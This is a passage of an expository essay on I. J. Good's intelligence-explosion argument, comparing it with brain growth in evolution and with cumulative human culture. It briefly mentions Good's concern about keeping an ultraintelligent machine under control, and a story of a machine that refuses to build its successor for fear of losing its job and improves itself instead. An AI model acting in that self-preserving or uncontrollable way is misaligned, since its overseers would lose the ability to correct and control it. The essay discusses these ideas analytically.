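# Good's intelligence explosion and how it differs from earlier growth of intelligence in evolution and culture

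## What Good meant by an intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which a machine that is better than people at designing machines designs an even better one, which does the same, and so on, so that machine intelligence quickly rises far above human intelligence. The statistician Irving John Good described the process in 1959 and named it in 1965.

Intelligence and knowledge were growing long before anyone built a computer. Natural selection produced brains in lineages that had none, and people then accumulated far more knowledge and technique over many generations than any of them could have worked out alone. Theorists disagree about how Good's process relates to this older growth. Some reserve the word "explosion" for what happens once machines pass human level, while others apply it to the whole history or to earlier episodes in it. Good wrote only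 a few paragraphs about the explosion in each of three texts, and the three describe slightly different events.

### The lecture of 1959

In a 1951 review of a book on computers by D. R. Hartree, Good guessed that a machine would go from being a man's intellectual inferior to his superior once it "could do its own programming" (Good 1951, *Reviews of Statistical and Economic Books*). The review does not describe an explosion, though Good later cited it as an early source for the idea. In the same year, Alan Turing said that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". He had in mind computers that learn and improve. Muehlhauser (2012) quotes the remark in a timeline of such arguments in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, and dates the explosion, as a particular mechanism, to Good's text of 1959.

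*Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959) is a lecture Good gave at IBM in December 1958, which the company issued the following June. Most of it concerns perceptrons, the networks of artificial neurons that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt hoped would learn to tell shapes apart without precise programming. Good describes the explosion on the last page. Once people have a machine that is "good enough", at a cost of perhaps $100 million, they can set it to designing a better one, and "at this point an 'explosion' will clearly occur". Machines would then take over all the problems of science and technology, and nobody would need to work any more. Whether the result was Utopia or the extermination of the human race would depend on how the machines handled things, so Good thought it important to give them the aim of serving human beings.

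Good then gave a second reason to expect suddenness. He supposed that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near a "critical size". If so, the world would pass very quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many exceedingly good ones. Unlike the first reason, this one doesn't depend on machines designing machines, since a large artificial brain could become useful all at once even if it never designed anything. Good therefore favoured work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, because that would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

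Good also made his first comparison with evolution in this lecture, while guessing that the work would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half. Evolution took many millions of years over a wide area to produce the human cortex, which counts against a quick success. But Good called natural evolution "extremely wasteful and blind", whereas people can control artificial selection intelligently, so he saw evolution's slowness as only weak evidence of difficulty. He also expected that within ten years electronic parts would run perhaps a million times as fast as neurons.

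### The essay of 1962

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, a 1962 essay for a collection of scientists' speculations, Good returns to evolution to judge which part of the problem is hardest. A human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, only about a million of them in human form. He concluded that the main problem is perhaps to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with that of a baby would then probably be possible at many times the expense, and a "further small percentage increase in cost" would produce a baby Newton or better.

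The steps in this ladder differ in size. The human stretch took up a tiny share of evolutionary time, which is why Good thought the hard part was reaching the level of a lizard. In money, though, going from lizard to baby is still a large step, and only the last step, from an ordinary baby to a genius, is cheap. Good's inference from time to difficulty is also weaker than he made it look, because it works only if the same things are hard for blind selection and for human engineers. His own remark of 1959 gives a reason to doubt that.

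Once the engineers had the baby genius, they would educate it, explain to it how it was built, and have it design a bigger and much more economical one. From then on, Good wrote, science would develop explosively. He expected "giant strides every month" in fields such as medicine and information retrieval, with human scientists perhaps reduced to a supporting role. He explained in an endnote, "By 'explosive' I mean far faster than has ever occurred before in any science."

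This is the nearest Good came to defining the explosion by comparison with the past, and he compared only the speed of scientific progress, not evolution or intelligence as such. A field could meet the definition through one very large jump, without any machine ever designing another. It could also meet it without machines, as Good recognized. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, which would leave computers "merely fantastically useful" for information retrieval and for routine work at great speed. In that case, the main hope of explosive progress in the sciences and arts would come from specially bred men and women. He thought it "odds on" that there is no ceiling, and added that if there is one, it might last only until the artificially bred geniuses attacked the problem.

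Good mainly had machines in mind, with selective breeding as a fallback. Selective breeding is an old technique, and it is slow because each round has to wait for children to grow up. He applied the same adjective to both, which shows how loosely the word was used in 1962. An editor's note at the end of the essay adds a different limit, that some problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make headway.

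### The argument of 1965

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) is a long paper on brains, meaning and memory. The passage that later writers quote defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", then argues in two sentences that such a machine would lead to an intelligence explosion. The steps below give that argument, with one addition.

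1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every human being at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. (Unstated.) Those machines could in turn design better ones, and so on.
5. So there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and it would leave human intelligence far behind.
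6. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Step 3 leaves out some reasoning, since a machine could design better than people without being able to design something better than itself. But people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so a designer far better than they are should be able to improve on it. This argument works if a better machine is physically possible and if the human designers were limited by skill rather than by money, materials or the time it takes to run experiments. Good did not discuss the second condition.

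The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that step 4, the repetition, is only "implicit" in Good's passage. In this step, a first AI system creates a second, which creates a third, each better than the last at the research that produces the next. Good comes closest to stating this in his introduction, where he says that later machines "will all be designed by ultraintelligent machines". Without step 4 there is no explosion, only one improvement beyond the best that people can do. Even with it, the conclusion is not unquestionable, because the gains could shrink. If the first redesign adds one unit of ability, the second half a unit, the third a quarter, and so on, the machines keep improving each other forever but never gain more than two units in total.

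The definition in step 1 is also stronger than the argument requires. After step 2, the argument depends only on the machine's ability to design machines, not on whether it surpasses every poet and judge. In 1959 Good had asked only for a machine that was "good enough", meaning good enough at design. By 1965 he had raised the threshold to general superiority, perhaps because he thought the extra distance was short. The physicist B. V. Bowden had argued on British television that there was no point in building a machine as clever as a person, because people already have an easier way of producing human brains. Good replied that Bowden had overlooked the explosion, and that if people could build a machine of ordinary intelligence, then "at double the cost" it could fairly probably be ultraintelligent. He had expressed the same idea earlier when he described the cheap step from baby to baby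 Newton.

In response to a story in which a machine refuses to design a better one for fear of losing its job, Good noted that such a machine could gradually improve itself by acquiring new equipment. The explosion could therefore happen through a single machine rebuilding itself, without a line of separate successors. In 1962 he had already suggested letting a selfish machine improve itself by becoming larger. He also remarked then that if several machines communicated closely enough, it would be a matter of definition whether there were several or one.

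Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and in 1962 he had guessed 1978. No such machine existed by either date. The missed dates bear on his judgement of the engineering, but they do not affect his argument that an intelligence explosion would follow once someone built one.

### How fast is an explosion?

None of the three texts specifies what curve the growth would follow. "Explosion" suggests growth faster than ordinary compounding, but growth can be fast in several ways, and the differences matter for any comparison with evolution or culture.

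Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate, so the doubling time never changes. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches 32 after five years and 1,024 after ten. Money at fixed compound interest also grows exponentially, but more slowly.

Super-exponential growth, in Ord's definition, is growth that eventually overtakes every exponential. A second quantity that also starts at 1, but doubles in the first year, triples in the second, quadruples in the third, and so on, reaches 720 after five years and about 40 million after ten. After 21 years it overtakes even an exponential that grows tenfold every year. A temporary rise in the growth rate is not enough, because a quantity whose rate rises from 10% towards 15% and stays there will eventually fall behind one that grows at a steady 20%.

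In a more extreme case, which Ord calls singular growth, the mathematical model reaches infinity at a finite date. He takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI systems do the work of making computers faster and themselves run on those computers. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the second takes one, the third half a year, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects this literally to happen; something would stop the real process first.

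Good's steps are compatible with any of these curves. If each machine is 50% better than the last and takes a year to make, growth is exponential. That could still satisfy his 1962 definition, provided no science had ever grown so fast. His argument gives the order of events but not their rates, so "explosion" in his sense covers a wide range of curves, some of which look much like past growth.

### Four questions for any process of growth

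Curves alone will not separate Good's process from the older ones, then, because two quite different mechanisms can trace the same curve. It helps to ask four things of whatever makes intelligence or knowledge grow:

1. What does the improving?
2. What does it improve?
3. Does the improvement reach the improving process itself?
4. How long does one round take, from one improvement to the next that builds on it?

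In Good's account, people improve the machines until one is good enough to take over, and from then on machines do the improving. He wrote that until someone builds an ultraintelligent machine, perhaps the best intellectual feats will come from men and machines working in very close relationship. In 1959 and 1965 he described an explosion in the machines' own ability, with scientific progress as a consequence, while in 1962 he described an explosion in scientific progress itself.

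One of Good's distinctions helps with the third question, although he introduced it for another purpose. In the IBM lecture, he said that an organization learns if it modifies its procedure in the light of experience in a way that tends to improve it. Its method of making those modifications is also a procedure, of "type II", which the organization may improve as well. A clerk who files faster this month than last has learned in the first sense, while one who has become better at finding faster ways to file has learned in the second. Good applied this distinction to brains and automata that learn, but his explosion takes the second form, since each new machine is both the product of the design process and its next designer. The bred geniuses he described in 1962 fit less neatly, because they would do better science and might clear the way for better machines, but Good did not suggest that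 they would become better at breeding.

Ord calls the fourth quantity the generation time, by analogy with population growth, where it is the average age of a parent at the birth of each child. Good gave no figure for it. His "giant strides every month" describe what the machines would do for medicine and information retrieval, not how long a machine would need to produce its successor. Part of that time would be spent thinking, which he expected electronic parts to speed up enormously. The rest would be spent making and installing the new equipment, and faster thinking does not automatically shorten that part.

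## How biological evolution raised intelligence

Natural selection is the oldest process that has raised intelligence. It operates wherever individuals differ in heritable ways that affect how many descendants they leave. It favors reproductive success, so brains get better only in lineages where a better brain leads to more offspring despite the energy it needs. A human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy.

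A better brain does little to improve natural selection itself. A cleverer ape may find more food and raise more young, but its genes still mutate at random, and it still takes whole lifetimes for each mutation to prove useful or harmful. In Good's account, by contrast, each machine designs the next.

One round of selection takes a generation, about 25 years in the human line. The wait between one improvement and another that builds on it is much longer, because a new mutation starts in a single individual and has to spread. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky uses a standard formula from population genetics in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). If carriers of a mutation leave 1 + s offspring for every one that others leave, the mutation has roughly a 2s chance of spreading to the whole population, which takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations in a population of N. With a 3% advantage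 and half a million individuals, the chance is 6% and the spread takes about 875 generations, or some 22,000 years.

If a second mutation is useful only in individuals that already carry the first, selection barely favors it until the first is common, which takes about 11,000 years, or half the time the first takes to spread. Selection can work on many unrelated improvements at once, but when each improvement depends on the one before it, this wait recurs at every step.

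### Brain size in the fossil record

Brains rarely fossilize, but skulls do, and a cast of a mammal's skull cavity (an endocast) closely matches the brain that filled it. The neuroscientist Harry Jerison spent decades measuring these casts. His last paper, *Digitized endocasts and brains* (Jerison, Early and colleagues, 2025), covers 172 specimens, 129 of them fossils.

In its tables, *Arctocyon*, a mammal of 58 million years ago that weighed about 16 kg, has a brain of 7 ml, while a 15 kg coyote has one of 98 ml. The neocortex, the layered outer part of the mammalian brain, took up about 20% of the cortical surface 60 million years ago and now takes up about 50% on average, with a maximum near 80% in primates. These figures are rough. Jerison died while the paper was in review, and his coauthors warn that they could not trace the sources of all the body weights and that his statistics ignore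 how closely the species are related.

The most repeated growth rate comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote in the online magazine Edge that the mass of the largest nervous systems had doubled about every 15 million years since the Cambrian explosion half a billion years ago, from a fraction of a microgram to several kilograms, with abrupt drops when catastrophes eliminated the largest animals. The figures are consistent, since half a billion years allows about 33 doublings, which turn half a microgram into about 4 kg.

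In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson estimated a much slower rate from data published in 1983. The mass of the largest animal doubled about every 70 million years, and brain size relative to body size about every 50 million. Combining these, the largest brain doubled in size every 34 million years, or about 16 times since the Cambrian.

Hanson's 16 doublings multiply brain mass by about 65,000, while Moravec's 33 multiply it by more than eight billion. Both estimates end at a modern brain of several kilograms, so they differ in the starting mass. Hanson's rate implies that the largest Cambrian brain weighed a little under a tenth of a gram. Moravec's starting mass is at most a thousandth of his figure for an insect. Some Cambrian predators were tens of centimetres long, so Hanson's figure seems better for the largest nervous system of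 the time, while Moravec's may suit the first animals that had a nervous system.

A doubling time calculated from two endpoints doesn't show that growth was steady between them. About a third of the growth in Hanson's figure comes from growth in body size. A maximum over all species can also rise because species multiply and spread out in size, without any general tendency towards bigger brains.

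### The hominin brain

The record is much better for hominins, the branch of the apes that includes humans and their extinct relatives. By the usual account, their brains grew from about 400 to 1,350 cubic centimetres in three million years, which is 1.75 doublings, or one every 1.7 million years. *Evolution, development, and plasticity of the human brain* gives a range of 375 to 425 cubic centimetres for adult females of *Australopithecus afarensis*, which fits the starting figure.

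In *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, the palaeontologist Philip Gingerich (2022) checked the rate against a series of 233 specimens from fourteen earlier studies, rather than just two endpoints. He fitted a line to the logarithm of brain volume and found that volume doubled every 1.7 million years, or every 1.8 million when he grouped the specimens into periods of 100,000 years. This is nine to twenty times as fast as the growth of the largest brains since the Cambrian, depending on whether one uses Moravec's rate or Hanson's for that growth. But people single out the hominin lineage because its brain grew so much.

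Brain size also grew less steadily than the average suggests. Gingerich found little or no net growth from 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago, growth until 1.5 million, another standstill until 0.7 million, and then growth until about 10,000 years ago, followed by a slight decrease. Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve (2023), in *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, also call the increase extremely episodic, and they find that brains grew independently in at least three lineages of the genus *Homo*. They put the whole increase at fourfold over seven million years, or an average of only one doubling every 3.5 million years. The estimated rate depends a good deal on the starting date.

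*Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) analysed 285 skulls, correcting for body weight and following each species separately. It found that brains grew relative to bodies within species rather than in jumps when new species split off, and that they grew faster in later species than in early ones. To allow for uncertain dates and family relationships, the study repeated the analysis on 1,000 versions of the data and 1,000 possible family trees.

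The standstills Gingerich found are hard to reconcile with this gradual growth, though the two studies measure slightly different things, because Gingerich pooled the whole lineage and did not correct for body size. Both find faster growth late in the record than at its beginning. This acceleration isn't super-exponential growth in Ord's sense, because it stopped.

### What brain size does and does not show

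A larger brain does not always make an animal more intelligent, because large bodies have large brains for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. Jerison's tables include a fossil sperm whale with a brain of 2,246 ml, well above the human average, and a ground sloth weighing over a tonne whose 502 ml brain exceeds the 440 ml of the *Australopithecus* child from Taung.

Jerison corrected for body size with the encephalization quotient, which divides an animal's brain size by the size expected for its body. The expected size rises with body weight to the power 2/3, roughly as body surface area does. On this scale *Arctocyon* scores 0.09, the sloth 0.39, the coyote 1.34 and the Taung child 3.13. The order is believable, but the quotient leaves out how the brain works. It is also a ratio of two sizes, one of which someone has to guess from bones.

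Yudkowsky puts the correlation between brain size and IQ in humans at only about 0.3, and childhood nutrition or illness could explain part of that. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans. Yudkowsky thinks that most of the difference between *Australopithecus* and us comes from better "algorithms" for processing information, because brain size alone could have changed much faster than it did.

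Gingerich found that hominin brain size could shift by about 0.15 standard deviations from one generation to the next, which is typical of the changes biologists measure in living populations. The net change over 127,600 generations was about 13 standard deviations, a rate more than a thousand times lower. Had brain size grown by 0.15 standard deviations every generation, the whole increase would have taken about 90 generations. No population could keep that up, since it would use up its existing variation and have to wait for new mutations. Still, the gap between the two rates suggests that generation length did not limit brain growth, and that selection for larger brains was weak most of the time.

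Because an animal's energy is limited, a larger brain leaves less for its muscles or immune system. If hominins kept evolving larger brains anyway, the gain in offspring must have outweighed that loss.

An increase in brain size doesn't show which ability natural selection favored. In *Linked regularities in the development and evolution of mammalian brains*, Finlay and Darlington (1995) compared 131 species of primates, bats and insectivores and found that the size of each major brain part is highly predictable from the size of the whole. They concluded that selection for any one ability would most likely enlarge nearly the entire brain, except the parts that handle smell. An ability that wasn't selected for could therefore grow along with one that was.

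### When evolution changed how it works

Evolvability is a population's capacity to produce useful heritable variation. This capacity can itself evolve, so the way evolution improves organisms has not stayed exactly the same over four billion years.

The largest change to the process of evolution was probably sex. In a species that reproduces by copying, two useful mutations can end up in one individual only if the second arises in a descendant of the individual that had the first. Sexual recombination can combine mutations from two parents. This improvement is much like the one that Good's "type II" learning brings. But sex arose long before brains, so it had nothing to do with intelligence, and it did not make organisms better at inventing further improvements of that kind. Yudkowsky counts no comparable innovation during mammalian evolution.

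Learning, which is closely connected with intelligence, can steer genetic change even though offspring do not inherit what their parents learned. This is called the Baldwin effect, after the psychologist James Mark Baldwin. Suppose a useful behaviour needs ten yes-or-no settings in the brain, and nine correct settings are worth no more than none. Without learning, selection can't favour individuals that are nearly right. But suppose each individual is born with some settings fixed correctly and can try out the rest. One with eight fixed has four combinations to try, while one with five fixed has 32. The first will usually find the behaviour sooner and benefit longer, so genes that fix more settings correctly spread.

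In this case a better brain helps selection, because individuals born with only part of the behaviour can learn the rest and benefit from it. Without learning, only those born with all of it would benefit. But once everyone learns the behaviour quickly, being born with it brings little extra advantage, and selection for the inborn behaviour weakens.

Mate choice is the third route, and the one in which intelligence most directly influences selection. Tyler argues in *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now* that the growth of intelligence accelerated when organisms began to use intelligence to select mates. If clever animals prefer clever mates, a small mental advantage can bring a large advantage in offspring. This raises s in the formula for the spread of a mutation, and an increase from 1% to 3% cuts the spreading time from about 2,600 generations to 875. Selection for intelligence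 also strengthened without mate choice, because the more hominins did with their brains, the more their competition with each other depended on intelligence.

Feedback between brain size and sociality, culture, technology or language could help to explain why brains grew faster in later species. Püschel and colleagues say their result is consistent with such feedback. But Tattersall and colleagues think the irregular timing of brain growth is evidence against social interactions among hominins as the driver.

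Even if the feedback loop was strong, it could change only the strength and direction of selection. Mutations were still random, children still took many years to grow up, and a population could sustain only a limited amount of selection in total.

### Yudkowsky's argument from the hominins

Yudkowsky uses this history to ask how much ability a given increase in effort adds, and whether the effort needed for further gains rises sharply near the human level. If each gain in intelligence took ten times as much effort as the one before, machines that improve machines would soon stall.

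He replies that the hominin record doesn't fit this pattern. By his dates, *Australopithecus* took 3.2 million years to evolve into *Homo erectus*. The next step, to *Homo sapiens*, took 1.8 million years, not ten times as long as the first. Brain size grew about fourfold, not a hundredfold, so large gains in ability did not need exponentially more tissue.

Yudkowsky also argues from the brain's energy use. If a mutation let a brain do the same work with less energy, and extra thinking were worth little, selection would favour a smaller brain and free the saved energy for the rest of the body. Hominin brains improved and grew, so extra thinking must have remained worthwhile. Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox. For example, cheaper lighting can lead people to spend more on light in total. Yudkowsky admits that this argument shows the direction of the returns but very little about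 their size.

One objection is that time is a poor measure of how much selection took place, since selection on brains could have become a thousand times stronger in the last two million years. Yudkowsky replies that weakly beneficial mutations spread too rarely and too slowly for evolution to build much out of them. A mutation with an advantage of only 0.1% has a 0.2% chance of spreading through a population, and in a population of half a million it takes about 26,000 generations, or 650,000 years, to do so. He concludes that the mutations that made the human brain must have brought decent advantages, even towards the end. He allows one exception, runaway mate choice, in which tiny differences can bring large reproductive advantages, but he thinks it takes a "baroque" reading of the evidence to infer diminishing returns from it.

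The loophole looks wider than that, because the formula sets a minimum for a mutation's reproductive advantage, not for how much it raises intelligence. Anything that increases the reproductive advantage of being slightly cleverer than one's neighbours can hide shrinking gains in intelligence. Rivalry within a group can have this effect, as can a stock of techniques that a slightly better learner can absorb, and both are ordinary conditions for hominins.

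Yudkowsky also argues that if returns were diminishing, it would be surprising to see one species far ahead of the rest, because others should be catching up. This is the case with poison, where millions of species are poisonous and none has taken over. But for most of the last two million years there were close competitors. Several hominin species lived at the same time, and at least three lineages were evolving larger brains. The gap between people and chimpanzees is so wide partly because the species in between died out.

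The evolutionary record shows no sign that improvement was approaching a limit at the human level, and evolution got that far despite being a very crude process. That counts against the view that intelligence always becomes exponentially harder to increase. It doesn't show how steep the returns were, or how far above the human level they continue.

### Christiano's objection

In a 2018 essay on how quickly advanced AI would arrive, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that evolution had selected chimpanzees for getting by as chimpanzees, not for technology, science or the ability to accumulate culture. He was replying to people who expect a sudden jump in AI, who often point out that humans build cities and chimpanzees do not, though their brains are similar and their lines separated recently. Because chimpanzees had not been selected for technology, he argued, it should not be surprising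 if a few simple changes would make them far better at it. On his account, when the selection pressure shifted, easy improvements were available and the gains came quickly.

On this account, the jump reflects a change in what evolution selected for. Christiano thinks AI companies will not go through such a change, because they have been trying to make their systems useful from the start and make the easy improvements as they go. He also doubts that people owe their success mainly to superior individual intelligence, which is a question about culture.

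The fossils support his premise. A steady push towards bigger brains would not produce Gingerich's two standstills, which lasted 1.2 million and 0.8 million years. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* finds repeated shifts towards larger brains for body size along the human line. Among other primates, it finds that relative brain size rose in capuchins and fell in howler monkeys and colobus monkeys. For howler monkeys, the drawbacks of a larger brain apparently outweighed the benefits.

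Yudkowsky agrees that selection on brains probably became much stronger in hominins, but he and Christiano draw different conclusions from this. Yudkowsky wants to show that returns did not collapse. Stronger selection is compatible with that claim but weakens the evidence for it, because quick gains from a stock of neglected improvements are a poor guide to returns after the stock runs out. Christiano's objection strongly supports his own claim that human evolution gives no reason to expect a sudden leap in AI. The objection would fail if AI developers turned out to have neglected something important, as evolution neglected technology. That could happen, for instance, if an ability that matters a great deal for AI research brings in no money until it is nearly complete.

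### From evolution to engineering

Both arguments have to infer what is hard for engineers from what was hard for evolution, as Good's guess about the lizard did in 1962. Yudkowsky states the assumption that whatever natural selection managed should be easier for engineers, because they can hold a whole design in mind and fix its problems in advance. His example is the freely rotating wheel, which evolution has produced only a handful of times because half-finished versions are useless.

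Even if every step toward human intelligence is easier for engineers than it was for evolution, some steps may be much easier and others only slightly. Yudkowsky considers a case where people need 80 years to build an AI at the level of *Homo erectus* and another 90 to reach *Homo sapiens*. This is possible if everything up to *erectus* is far easier for engineers than it was for evolution and the last stretch is only slightly easier. He would be astonished to see it, since the two species share nearly all of their brain architecture and nobody has evidence for such a sudden change in relative difficulty. His reasoning is good if engineers build something like an *erectus* brain. If they reach similar performance by another route, as chess programs did when they matched and then beat human champions, the order of steps in evolution is a poor guide.

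### Looking back from a species that succeeded

The fact that intelligence evolved on Earth doesn't show that it was likely to evolve. Even if intelligence almost never evolves, any observers will find that it evolved on their own planet.

Observers can only find themselves on a planet where evolution produced them, and Yudkowsky draws on work by Hanson, and by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, on how much this can distort the timing of evolution's steps. In one example, many lockpickers each have five hours to open five locks in a row, though each lock would normally take ten hours or a hundred. Almost all of them fail, but the few who succeed take about 50 minutes per lock on average, with 50 minutes left over, and they open the hundred-hour locks as quickly as the ten-hour ones. So if evolution had to pass several very unlikely steps, observers should find those steps spaced roughly evenly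 through their planet's history, however difficult each one was.

The last stretch of human evolution was far too short to be a plausible hard step, meaning one so improbable that it would usually take longer than the time available. If there were five hard steps over four billion years, the chance that a particular one took three million years or less would be under half a percent. For the roughly 50 million years from mouse-like ancestors to humans, the chance is about 6%. Yudkowsky concludes that the hard steps, if there were any, came early, perhaps with the origin of life or of multicellular organisms, and that the evolution of chimpanzee-like minds into human ones was about as smooth as it looks.

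The time an evolutionary step took can indicate how unlikely it was if there were repeated chances for it to happen. Some steps may have had only one chance. If only an ape that already had free hands and lived in groups could evolve human intelligence, and only while a certain habitat lasted, then the step had to happen quickly or not at all. Its speed would therefore not indicate how unlikely it was.

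The luck involved in evolving intelligence may not matter much to engineers, who don't have to repeat it because they can study the brains it produced. Yudkowsky, for example, would expect people to take apart mouse brains and copy them if AI got stuck for decades at the level of a lizard.

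## How human culture accumulates knowledge while brains stay the same

Anatomically modern humans have existed for about 200,000 years, and for nearly all of that time their technology hardly changed. According to *Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture*, settled farming, draft animals, metallurgy, writing and cities date from the last 10,000 years, and many foraging societies kept their stone-age techniques until they came into contact with the modern world. Brains did not grow in those 10,000 years, and in Gingerich's fossil series they shrank a little.

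Cumulative culture is the knowledge and techniques that build up over generations beyond what one person could invent alone. People improve a shared stock of tools, techniques and institutions by inventing things and choosing whose inventions to copy, while their brains stay the same. These improvements indirectly help people make further ones. Better farming feeds more potential inventors, and writing preserves ideas after the people who had them die. One round of improvement can take as little time as watching a neighbour and doing slightly better, or as long as raising a child.

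### The ratchet and the collective brain

Many animals learn from one another, so neighbouring groups of the same species can have different habits. *What is cumulative cultural evolution?* recounts how, in the 1990s, the anthropologists Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson and the psychologist Michael Tomasello argued that human culture differs because it accumulates. Tomasello compared it to a ratchet, a toothed wheel that turns only one way. If one person carves a crude fish hook and another adds a barb, the next child to learn starts from the barbed hook. Each generation keeps the better modifications and drops the worse ones, so what people inherit "often goes beyond what any generation could have produced on their own" (O'Madagain and Tomasello, 2021, *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture*).

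To accumulate knowledge, a culture needs accurate copying as well as new ideas. Suppose a technique has ten necessary steps and each learner gets each step right 90% of the time. About a third of learners then acquire the whole technique, and the chance that it passes intact through five learners in a row is about half a percent. With 99% accuracy per step, that chance is about 60%.

*The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* found a threshold of this kind in computer simulations. When the simulated animals already learned widely from one another, social learning and large brains evolved under a wide range of conditions once copying was more than 85% accurate. When most animals began as solitary learners, which is more realistic, the threshold rose to nearly 100%. These numbers may be too high, because the researchers deliberately designed the simulation to disfavor social learning. A threshold would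 still help explain why many species have traditions but very few, perhaps only one, have a ratchet.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and his collaborator Michael Muthukrishna describe a society as a "collective brain". *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* argues that an innovation no more needs a particular innovator than a thought needs a particular neuron. On this view, large advances come mostly from luck and from combining existing ideas. The pace of innovation then depends on how many people each person can learn from, how accurately they copy, and how varied their ideas and practices are, so it can increase without anyone becoming cleverer.

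Christine Caldwell and Ailsa Millen reproduced the ratchet in a laboratory by replacing the members of small groups one at a time. Two of their tasks, described in *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, were to make a paper aeroplane that flew far and to build a tall tower from spaghetti and modelling clay. Results improved over successive attempts, though a different person made each attempt and everyone had the same amount of time.

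### The wheel experiment

Those experiments left open whether the later participants understood aeroplanes and towers better or had merely copied good ones. In 2019, Maxime Derex and colleagues, including Boyd, distinguished between these possibilities using a wheel that rolled down a one-metre sloping track. The wheel had four spokes, each with a sliding weight that could be set to any of 12 positions, giving 20,736 possible arrangements. Weights near the axle make the wheel easier to spin, while weights high and towards the front give it a better start. The fastest arrangement is a compromise between the two.

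The participants, students in Lille, worked alone, one after another, in chains of five. Each had five attempts, learned the wheel's speed after each one, and passed the last two arrangements and their speeds to the next person. They earned money for fast wheels, including the first two wheels made by the next person. After their attempts, they looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would be faster, or whether the two would tie.

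Over 14 chains, the average speed on the last attempt rose from 124 metres an hour for the first person to 146 for the fifth. The fastest possible wheel did about 154, so the chains achieved about 70% of the possible improvement. Understanding didn't improve, as the first participants scored 4.6 out of ten on the prediction test and the last scored 4.5, both a little above the 3.3 expected from guessing.

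In another 14 chains, participants could also write down a theory of the wheel for their successor. Speed rose at about the same rate, and understanding again barely changed. Of the 56 people who inherited a theory, only six received one that covered both effects, and 18 received something irrelevant. Those whose theory covered one effect mostly tried wheels that fitted it, and then did better on questions about that effect and worse on questions about the other.

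The psychologist Olivier Morin called the study "very clever and flawlessly executed" in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, but he pointed out that the students did not tinker at random. They avoided adjustments that would have made the wheel worse in every respect, so their partial understanding helped. Derex's team accepts that individual intelligence plays a part, but researchers still disagree about how large that part is. *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, a critical study of this line of research, contrasts researchers who think complex technology can develop without explicit causal understanding with those who think it cannot.

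The set-up also favoured blind improvement, since a computer reported each wheel's speed at once and only two properties affected it. People trying to improve a medicine or a constitution get slower and less clear feedback. But the experiment does show that a design can get much better while its designers' understanding of it does not improve. In this respect culture resembles natural selection, which also preserves what works without any understanding of why it works. Culture differs in that people's guesses are better than random and it can work much faster, since a round of the experiment took about twenty minutes.

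### Intelligence and techne

The fifth participants in Derex's experiment made faster wheels than the first but were no better at predicting which wheel would win. In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Jebari and Lundborg (2018) make a distinction that fits this result. They define intelligence as an individual's cognitive capacity, and "techne" as a more general ability to solve problems, for example with the help of technological artefacts. They argue that human intelligence has changed little in historical time, while human techne has improved a great deal.

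This distinction matters for the second step of Good's argument, that designing machines is an intellectual activity. It is one, but engineers also rely on software, laboratories, colleagues and a vast body of published work, so their success depends on techne. Good compared his machine with a single person, but a company with 10,000 engineers already surpasses any one engineer at designing machines, and such companies have long used their machines to help design better ones without setting off an explosion in Good's sense. To set one off, a machine would have to outdo not just one person but the organizations that people design machines with, or join one and make it much more productive.

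Jebari and Lundborg also argue that techne varies more from person to person than intelligence does, and they infer that machines would probably take a "prolonged rather than explosive" path from below human techne to above it. Machines that improve steadily take longer to cross a wide range of human ability than a narrow one. This inference is weaker than the distinction between techne and intelligence, because it assumes steady improvement. A machine that acquired much of human knowledge at once would not have to move through the range gradually. The width of the range also does not limit what happens above it.

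Other writers take the collective side of techne further. The economist Glen Weyl, in Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025), says that superintelligence is "already all around us" in corporations, democracies, religions and cultures, because these can do things no human can do alone. Vinding (2020), in *When Machines Improve Machines*, argues that building better machines draws on nearly the whole economy, so asking whether intelligence can explode amounts to asking whether the economy can. Economists have studied the second question over a very long period.

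### Kremer's model

In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer used a five-step model to explain why the human population grew faster and faster for most of history. The model assumes that people in every generation are equally inventive.

1. Output depends on technology A and population p: Y = A × p^α. Land is fixed, so extra hands add less and less, and α is below 1. Kremer's estimates suggest about 2/3.
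2. Output per person is therefore A / p^(1−α). It rises with better technology and falls with more people.
3. Kremer borrows an assumption from Thomas Malthus: population grows when income per person is above a certain level and shrinks when it is below. Better technology then ends up feeding more people at the old income. With α = 2/3, doubling A eventually supports eight times as many people.
4. Each person has the same small chance of inventing something, and an idea does not get used up when others adopt it. So technology grows at the percentage rate g × p, where g is the inventiveness of one person.
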